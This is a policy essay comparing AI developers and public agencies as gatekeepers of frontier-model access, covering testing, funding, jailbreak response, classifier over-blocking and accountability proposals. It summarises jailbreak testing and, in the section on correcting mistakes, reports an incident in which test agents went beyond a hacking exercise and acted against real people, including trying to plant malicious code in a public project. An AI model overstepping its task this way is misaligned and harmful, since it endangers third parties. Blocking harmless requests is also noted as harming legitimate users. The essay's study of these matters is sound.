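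| | US framework | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Executive order | Legislation |
| Is access voluntary? | Officially yes | No |
| Can the public read the rules? | Only the June order | Yes |
| What triggers an evaluation? | A classified threshold for hacking ability | Doubts about compliance, or concerns about systemic risk |
| Does it help choose early users? | Yes | No |

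Published rules don't guarantee good decisions, and a European official could start an investigation for political reasons too. But a developer would know which power the official was using and could challenge it in court. The EU's procedure is slower, which would be a serious drawback if a released model needed to be withdrawn within hours.

In June, Anthropic proposed a middle option, in which the government could block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would give developers protection that Anthropic didn't have on June 12. But a hospital that failed to get early access would still have nobody to appeal to unless the law also covered the choice of trusted partners.

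## Do developers respond to misuse better than public agencies?

Defenders of private gatekeeping say that a public gatekeeper would be slower and less competent, even without political interference. They are right about speed in the smallest decisions, because a developer can block a request in seconds and close an account the same day. Their claim about competence is weaker, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards about as well as anyone, and American agencies are held back more by a lack of money, legal power and independence than by a lack of skill.

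To compare developers and agencies fairly, we need to look at what they can see, how quickly and precisely they act, what incentives they have, and how they correct mistakes.

### What developers and agencies can see

A developer sees every request to its closed models. It can review an account's history and close the account without a warrant, a hearing or another organization's records, so a ban can follow within hours of the first alert. Complicated cases take longer. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign. There seem to be no public figures on how long attackers typically go before being banned.

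An agency usually learns about misuse from a victim, an informant or the developer itself, and then has to ask for the logs.

But a developer that sees every request may still not know who is making it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since April 7, the day Anthropic announced that it would limit the model to selected organizations. According to Fortune (2026), they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

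Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and some documents, and it isn't clear when Anthropic first noticed the group. Still, this should have been an easy case, because Anthropic was serving only about 50 organizations, all of which it had chosen, and it considered the model too dangerous for anyone else. The failure had little to do with classifiers. A developer that admits an organization also depends on how carefully that organization and its suppliers protect their logins.

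Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the outside group had access to Anthropic's Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did. CISA is one of the main public defenders against cyberattacks and helps protect US civilian government networks.

Agencies can see some things that developers can't. AISI can compare models from competing companies with their safeguards switched off, and it works with British intelligence. It's less clear how much AISI knows about how developers build their models. It says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers aren't told how top models are trained.

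### Staff, money and powers

Four public bodies do much of the relevant work in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed CAISSI, tests frontier models.

| Body | Staff | Annual funding | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Probably a few dozen | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | Nothing |
| CISA (US) | About 2,400 in late 2025 | About $3 billion, before proposed cuts | Urgent fixes on federal civilian networks |
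| AISI (UK) | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million | Nothing |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 125 in 2025 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Documents, evaluations, and limits on a model or its withdrawal |

CAISI is short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times the funding, because it includes the loan that brings CAISI's total for this year to about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimated that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

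CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. According to Transformer, people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the center still had no permanent head.

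CISA is far larger, but it mostly protects networks and has no power over AI models. It lost about a thousand employees during 2025, and the Stimson Center notes that the administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. The proposed cut is almost a quarter of what the agency had and more than forty times CAISI's funding this year. It would come as AI is finding flaws faster than people can fix them.

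The UK chose not to give AISI legal powers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that the UK created it to monitor risks but held back from regulating frontier development. The EU's AI Office is the only one of the four with real authority over developers. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are too new for anyone to know how well the office will use them.

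### Are public testers less skilled?

The best evidence that developers don't respond better comes from the testing of Fable 5. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. According to SC Media, they made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. Specialist testing firms that Anthropic hired didn't find a universal jailbreak either. AISI, a public agency, made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window".

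AISI, a public agency, apparently got further towards a jailbreak in a short test than a large number of private bounty hunters did in a long one. The comparison wasn't controlled, and AISI may have had better access or information. Its progress also fell short of a jailbreak, and at the end of June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal one. Anthropic reported AISI's progress itself, although doing so made its new safeguards look weaker.

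AISI has had similar results with other companies' models. The New York Times reports that AISI's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and that it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. Many of its staff came from OpenAI, Google or British intelligence. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. AISI could be fragile because it depends on people willing to accept far lower pay.

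CAISI's record is harder to judge. Transformer says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It also says the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer because it has less than a third of AISI's staff, or it may have reported its findings privately.

The two agencies can also work quickly. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in July, AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities one week after Moonshot launched the model. AISI depends on developers for access to closed models, so it can assess those models this quickly only when the developers cooperate.

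### How fast can a public body act?

Being able to test a model quickly doesn't give an agency the power to order anyone to act on the results. Some agencies outside AI do have that power. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order that identifies a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft and sets out what operators must do before flying it again. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day, while other 737s kept flying.

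The FAA has been slower when the cause was less obvious. After a second 737 MAX 8 crashed in March 2019, the agency took three days to ground the model, and China and the EU did so first. Its emergency directive after the first crash had only changed the instructions for pilots. A regulator with emergency powers can therefore still act too late or order the wrong remedy.

CISA has a similar power over federal civilian agencies. On December 13, 2020, it learned that spies had hidden malicious code in network software made by SolarWinds. That night it ordered agencies to disconnect the affected products and report back by noon the next day. But the spies had already been inside some networks for months, and the government acted only after a private security company, FireEye, discovered them and told it what had happened.

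The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also fast, but blunt. The FAA's 2024 order covered one part on one model of aircraft and set out how the aircraft could return to service. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was not that narrow and gave no way to restore service. A law on frontier models could give an agency something closer to an airworthiness directive. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns.

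Public bodies are much slower at punishing companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On November 16, about four months later, California sued over this and dozens of other incidents (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). Four months is quick for a lawsuit but too slow to stop an attack in progress.

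### Two responses to one jailbreak

The jailbreak behind the June directive shows how precisely each side can act. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. Anthropic repeated the demonstration with eight other models, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded.

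The government responded by cutting off every user. Anthropic consulted officials and trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. This was more precise, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which affected users who had never heard of the jailbreak.

This wasn't an accident of a rushed fix. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post on the safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

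- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use** includes authorized break-in tests, which look like real attacks.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other available models can already find.
- **Benign use** includes debugging and installing patches.

Anthropic meant Fable 5's classifiers to block everything in the first two categories. It expected to allow many low-risk requests but still blocked "a large fraction" of them. A developer can adjust this boundary far more finely than an agency could. But deciding where it should be partly means weighing inconvenience to defenders against protection from attackers, and engineers have no special authority on that tradeoff.

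### Incentives

A developer has good commercial reasons to catch attackers. A disaster could ruin its reputation, bring lawsuits or lead a government to shut its model down. In the month before the Fable launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on misuse. CAISI couldn't have done that with a few dozen employees and a budget set by Congress.

The same company wants to launch its model soon and keep its customers. Delaying Fable 5 until its safeguards were more precise would have hurt Anthropic directly, while false positives mostly harm users. The company loses business when a frustrated customer leaves, but it doesn't bear the harm when a vaccine arrives late or a small firm never finds a flaw.

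Government pressure can lead developers to block more legitimate use. After the government took Anthropic's best models off the market, the company accepted more false positives to block Amazon's jailbreak, even though it thought the jailbreak was minor. A developer in that position would rather inconvenience many programmers than risk further action by the Commerce Department.

Agencies don't lose revenue when a launch is late, but officials may worry more about being blamed for a disaster than about research that never happens. They also answer to politicians. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The joint report on Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the ban can't have been complete, though that report concerned a Chinese model. By October the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios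 and the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)).

Some people think this could bring CAISI more money and influence. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. The worry is reasonable even without proof of interference, since outsiders can't check findings that the center doesn't publish. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but the public had only the company's summary of the tests without the testers' own report.

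AISI is better protected. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. But it still relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them too badly. Even so, it has published criticisms of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### Correcting mistakes

Developers can correct a technical mistake quickly. Anthropic built and tested its new classifier in a little over two weeks, and it now has a team watching at all hours for reports of serious jailbreaks. The company is slower to find mistakes that only its users notice, such as a wrongful ban, and it decides for itself whether they were mistakes.

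AISI made a serious error of its own in July 2026. It was testing whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could solve a hacking exercise. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took action against real people and organizations. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a volunteer maintainer rejected it. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

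This went on for about three days before AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it was lucky, and a private developer with the same lapse would have faced harsh criticism. If agencies took over developers' work, they would probably have accidents too.

AISI's response was impressive. In its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the number of runs, named the models and admitted that it had not reconsidered its rules on internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also said that it intended to have METR, an independent research group, review the incident, though the two were still working out the scope. In October AISI published two follow-ups, one on its security changes and one on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The public has learned much less about how strangers came to use Mythos Preview, an incident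 that Bloomberg brought to light.

Agencies aren't always this open, but legislators can press a secretive one. On June 26, Senator Budd wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). More than four months later, the White House still did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center. A legislator can at least demand an explanation from an official and threaten the agency's budget, whereas a banned user can only write to the company again.

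### Which tasks suit which institution?

It makes sense to divide the work between developers and public agencies by how urgent each task is. Responding to an attack under way requires speed above all, while independence is more important for setting rules and judging whether a decision was fair.

| Task | Time available | Best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | Seconds | Developer |
| Banning an account | Hours | Developer, with outside review afterwards |
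| Restricting a whole model | Hours to days | Agency with a specific legal power |
| Setting criteria for access | Weeks to months | Public body, using developers' evidence |
| Hearing complaints | Days to weeks | Body independent of the developer |

No agency could review each blocked request while the user waited for an answer. Reviewing them would also help little, because a wrongly blocked request usually just leaves the user with a worse answer.

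Banning is more serious, and whether a developer should ban accounts before a review depends on how accurate its flags are. Suppose it flags 100 accounts, 80 of which belong to attackers, and an outside review takes three days and always gets the right answer. If the developer has to wait, the attackers get 240 more days of access in total. If it bans everyone first, the 20 innocent users lose 60 days in total. Banning first is better unless a lost day harms an innocent user more than four times as much as an extra day of access for an attacker harms other people.

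If only five of the 100 were attackers, waiting would give them 15 days of access, while banning first would make the innocent users lose 285. Banning first would then be justified only if a day of access for an attacker did 19 times as much harm as a day of lost access for an innocent user. That could be true of someone building ransomware, but probably not of someone running a spam account. When the suspected misuse is less dangerous and the flags are unreliable, the developer would do better to limit what the account can do until somebody has checked it.

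Developers' speed helps least in setting criteria, because the old rules stay in force while people argue about the new ones. Anthropic has already begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that rates the severity of a jailbreak from 0 to 4. The rating is based on the total of four scores, which measure how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, its severity is 0 whatever the other scores are.

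This is a sensible way to think about jailbreaks, and it needs technical knowledge that few agencies have. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals the software flaw Log4Shell. That would have been severe in December 2021, but its severity would be 0 today because every scanner can find the flaw. Criteria like these have to change as models improve, which is a good reason to keep developers involved.

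It is less obvious that developers should have the final say. Anthropic says other public models could do everything that Amazon's jailbreak got Fable 5 to do, so the jailbreak would presumably score 0. That means Anthropic, which lost 18 days of sales over the jailbreak, is helping to write a scale that makes the shutdown look unjustified. Anthropic may well be right, but a public body could test its claim, publish its reasons and adopt the scale with any changes it thought necessary. AISI has the skill to do this but lacks the authority. The EU's AI Office does have the authority, though it has yet to show that it can do the work well.

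Developers are least suited to hearing complaints about their own decisions, because they benefit from the rules and rarely suffer from the mistakes. An outside body would be slower, but most complaints can wait a few days. It would need access to the developer's records, and for Mythos-class models it would have to request them within 30 days, before Anthropic deletes them.

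## How could private gatekeeping be made accountable?

Anthropic decides appeals against its own refusals. Its managers, its board and whoever elects the board can overrule its staff. A US consumer protection agency has also begun to ask questions under its existing powers.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic set out its control structure on October 26, 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that two of its five classes of stock consist of a single share each. Neither pays its holder anything, but both carry a lot of power:

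- **Class T** belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect a majority of the board.
- **Class F** belongs to a holding company of the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors.

Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%. Anthropic warns them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold a class of shares with almost no voting rights. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their share of the vote, it follows the public vote. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have been in the holding company for 90 days.

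Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and they hold no equity in the company. Four of the five seats are filled. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

The trust's majority may be weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an essay from shortly before the filing, reports that the trust fills four of the seven board seats. One of those four was vacant, so the board could split three to three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break the tie. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders would largely run the company and could overrule the trust with the employees' support.

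This structure protects access decisions from shareholders who want looser safeguards and higher sales, because they can't force the founders to agree. But it also leaves a few people with even more discretion. The trust's directors could push for an outside appeals panel, but the structure doesn't require one, and nobody on the board represents the people Anthropic turns away.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

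The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. The inquiry became public on September 30, a day after technology leaders signed the voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*), the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

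On October 26, the day of Anthropic's share filing, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, though the agency didn't name them. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

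The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could cover some abuses of gatekeeping. If a developer promised to tell users whenever a weaker model answered them, and then secretly broke that promise, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. It would have a much harder case against a developer that openly refused access to a qualified applicant.

The inquiry also grew out of incidents in which developers were arguably too careless, such as models breaking into other companies' systems during tests. A developer that fears the FTC will probably block more requests, which makes things worse for the people it already excludes. So the inquiry makes developers more accountable for the harm their models do, but does little to help people they wrongly refuse.

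The FTC's independence is also open to question. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which sets White House policy towards the same developers. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. But OpenAI received the same kind of document demand, which is some evidence that the FTC isn't targeting only Anthropic.

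### Proposals that leave daily decisions with developers

The argument that gatekeeping amounts to regulatory power rests on four premises: (1) access is valuable, (2) few developers supply it, (3) those developers have wide discretion, and (4) people they refuse have little recourse. Most proposals for limiting that power weaken only one or two of these premises.

| Proposal | Premise it weakens | Main cost | Has anyone adopted it? |
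|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and refusal statistics | 3, and 4 a little | Attackers learn what to fake | Partly |
| A shared industry standard | 3 | Slow to agree, and its mistakes affect everyone | No |
| Equal treatment with a safety exception | 3 and 4 | Slower decisions, and help for rivals | Apparently not |
| Several centers that can object | 3 and 4 | Delay, and possibly more refusals | First steps only |
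| A research commons | 2 | A great deal of money, and another system to secure | Planned |
| Spending on resilience | 1 | Money and time | Partly |

#### Published criteria and refusal statistics

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of their criteria for access, but the criteria lack detail. For example, Anthropic asks for evidence of past security work but doesn't say how much is enough. Anthropic also publishes figures on account bans and appeals. Similar figures for its access programs would show how many organizations applied, how many it refused and why, and how often it reversed a decision.

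The most useful number may be how many decisions change after somebody challenges them, which Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* is the best sign of real control over a developer. They also warn that people will game any published figure. For example, a surgeon can keep his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A developer that reports only misuse could similarly improve its record by refusing everyone who looks doubtful. Publishing refusals as well would make this easier to notice.

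Attackers can read published criteria and forge the qualifications listed. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping secret how it detects forgeries.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three candidates for writing the criteria. Developers are fast, but nobody independent checks their work. Regulators have authority but are slow and make coarse distinctions. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, which would place each AI system in one of three tiers based on its capability, its autonomy, the fields it affects, and its intended use and safety record. The strictest result on any of these factors would decide the tier.

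That would help settle which models need restrictions, but it would do less to settle who gets access to the restricted models, because the top tier is open to "vetted organizations and purposes" and somebody would still have to do the vetting.

#### A shared industry standard

RUSI wants developers to agree on common levels of access, with published criteria and some recourse for people who are denied access. It objects that "trusted partner" is a political label used where a technical one is needed. A better system would borrow from information security, where users get only the access a task needs, for as long as the task lasts. For example, a firm hired to test a hospital's defenses could get exploit tools for that network until its contract ended.

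RUSI also expects a shared standard to make capture harder, because any exception a government wanted from one developer would be easier to see and resist.

When developers share a common standard, a user who fails it can't turn to another developer, so it matters whether the standard limits how strict developers can be. Safety standards usually set only a minimum level of caution, which leaves each developer free to be as strict as it likes. To limit that discretion, the standard would also need to set a maximum, so that developers had to admit any applicant who met the published requirements.

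RUSI admits that standards take a long time, and suggests starting with basic disclosure rules and a shared vocabulary before a formal standard. It names the Frontier Model Forum as one possible venue, but the Forum's members are the developers whose discretion the standard is supposed to limit.

#### Equal treatment: the case of two security firms

Konwinski's comparison of AI to railroads suggests another remedy. In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 barred railroads from giving some customers an unreasonable advantage over others. Under a similar rule, AI developers could refuse dangerous users but would have to treat similar users alike unless they had a specific safety reason not to.

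Suppose two security firms, Alder and Birch, apply for access to a model that can write working exploits. They have equal experience, equally clean records and equally secure systems, but Birch also sells an AI code scanner that competes with the developer's own. The developer accepts Alder and rejects Birch, citing safety. It might defend this decision in four ways.

1. *Fewer users means less risk.* If each firm has a 1% chance of leaking an exploit, admitting both raises the total risk from 1% to about 2%. That could justify admitting only one firm, but it doesn't explain why the one should be Alder. Drawing lots would be just as safe.
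2. *Birch might train its scanner on the model's answers.* This is a genuine concern, since a copy wouldn't have the original's safeguards. But the developer could first try something narrower, such as closer monitoring. If Birch had a history of distillation, the two firms' records wouldn't be equal and the developer could refuse it.
3. *Birch builds powerful models of its own and guards them badly.* This can be a good reason too, as long as the developer would also refuse a firm with the same weakness that wasn't a competitor.
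4. *Birch would learn how to improve its scanner.* This is a commercial reason, and the duty would rule it out.

The developer should admit Birch unless it has evidence for the second or third reason. It should also give Birch the same price, speed and number of users as Alder, or it could comply with the duty by selling its rival a worse service.

I think this is the right result, but the duty would be harder to enforce than the example suggests. No two real firms are exactly equal, so a developer that wants to exclude a competitor can nearly always find some difference to cite. Statistics would help if there were enough applicants. Suppose a developer admits 90% of qualified firms that don't compete with it, but only 10 of 20 equally qualified rivals. If it judged everyone by the same standard, it would admit 10 or fewer of those rivals only about once in 140,000 times. A single refusal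 is almost no evidence of bias, because the developer also refuses one in ten qualified firms that don't compete with it. Birch would therefore need an outside reviewer who could see the developer's evidence in confidence.

The review would take time, and sometimes the developer would have to act first and justify itself within a few days. The duty would also require developers to help their competitors. Perhaps for this reason, no frontier developer appears to have accepted it, although Anthropic let Google into Project Glasswing. A legislature could impose it with little difficulty under the private nondelegation doctrine, because the duty takes power away from developers rather than giving them more.

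#### Several centers that can each object

Rosenbacke and colleagues want control of frontier AI divided among several partly independent centers, each with its own way of objecting. Investors can withhold money, governments can attach conditions to contracts, and hospitals and banks can refuse to buy from a developer that won't say who is able to stop it. Each developer would also have an internal supervisor with the power to halt certain actions, such as releasing a very capable model. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, and the developer couldn't dismiss them.

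One proposal is to start with publication, which a developer can do alone, then move to contracts and eventually to law. New York's banks did something like this before the United States had a central bank, when their clearing house examined members and could expel them. Its authors acknowledge that such comparisons have limits and that a developer can walk away from a contract when it matters most. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

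Their proposal is about stopping training and release, and it would need to change to help people who want access. It may be sensible to let one objection hold up the release of a dangerous model, but applying the same rule to access would exclude more people. If four centers each wrongly object to 5% of good applicants, independently of one another, about 19% of good applicants would be rejected. An outside center would therefore limit a developer's power over users only if it could also object to refusals and make the developer reconsider them.

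As a first step, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as their employees. But by October, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, no developer had said who outside the company could stop anything.

#### A research commons

Konwinski proposes creating another supplier, a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could work with enough computing power to reach the frontier. In June, participants at Open Frontier, a meeting of academic and industry researchers, resolved to build one.

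He concedes it wouldn't match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes scarcity would lead its researchers to new methods. Even a second-best model would help. In the earlier example of a firm with two possible suppliers, a commons model worth $8m a year would cut the cost of being refused by both from $3m to $2m. A's power alone would still be $1m, because B would remain the firm's next best choice.

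The commons would also have to decide who could use its most dangerous models. It couldn't take back the weights once it published them, but keeping them on its own servers would make it a gatekeeper itself, though perhaps one with a better claim to act for the public. It would need companies to contribute and to share their best models, so at first it would partly depend on developers.

#### Spending on resilience

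The Stimson Center would rather reduce companies' need for access to restricted models. It recommends faster patching, more money for defense, and tools that detect intruders by their behavior, even when they exploit a previously unknown flaw. A company that can survive an attack by a Mythos-class model has less to lose when a developer denies it access.

In the earlier patching example, an organization that waited for the open-weight model was exposed for 90 days longer than one with early access. If better staffing cut patching from 120 days to 30, the organization with early access would finish long before the attackers arrived, and the excluded one would be exposed for only 30 days. The developer's choice of who gets early access would then make a difference of 30 days instead of 90.

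Strengthening defenses is probably the proposal with the fewest risks, since better defenses are useful whoever controls the models. But it takes years, and attacks will continue in the meantime. Anthropic has given money and usage credits towards it. The US government has done less than it could, promising better defenses in the June order while proposing to cut CISA's budget. Stronger defenses also help only with security, so they don't help a virologist whose questions are sent to a weaker model.
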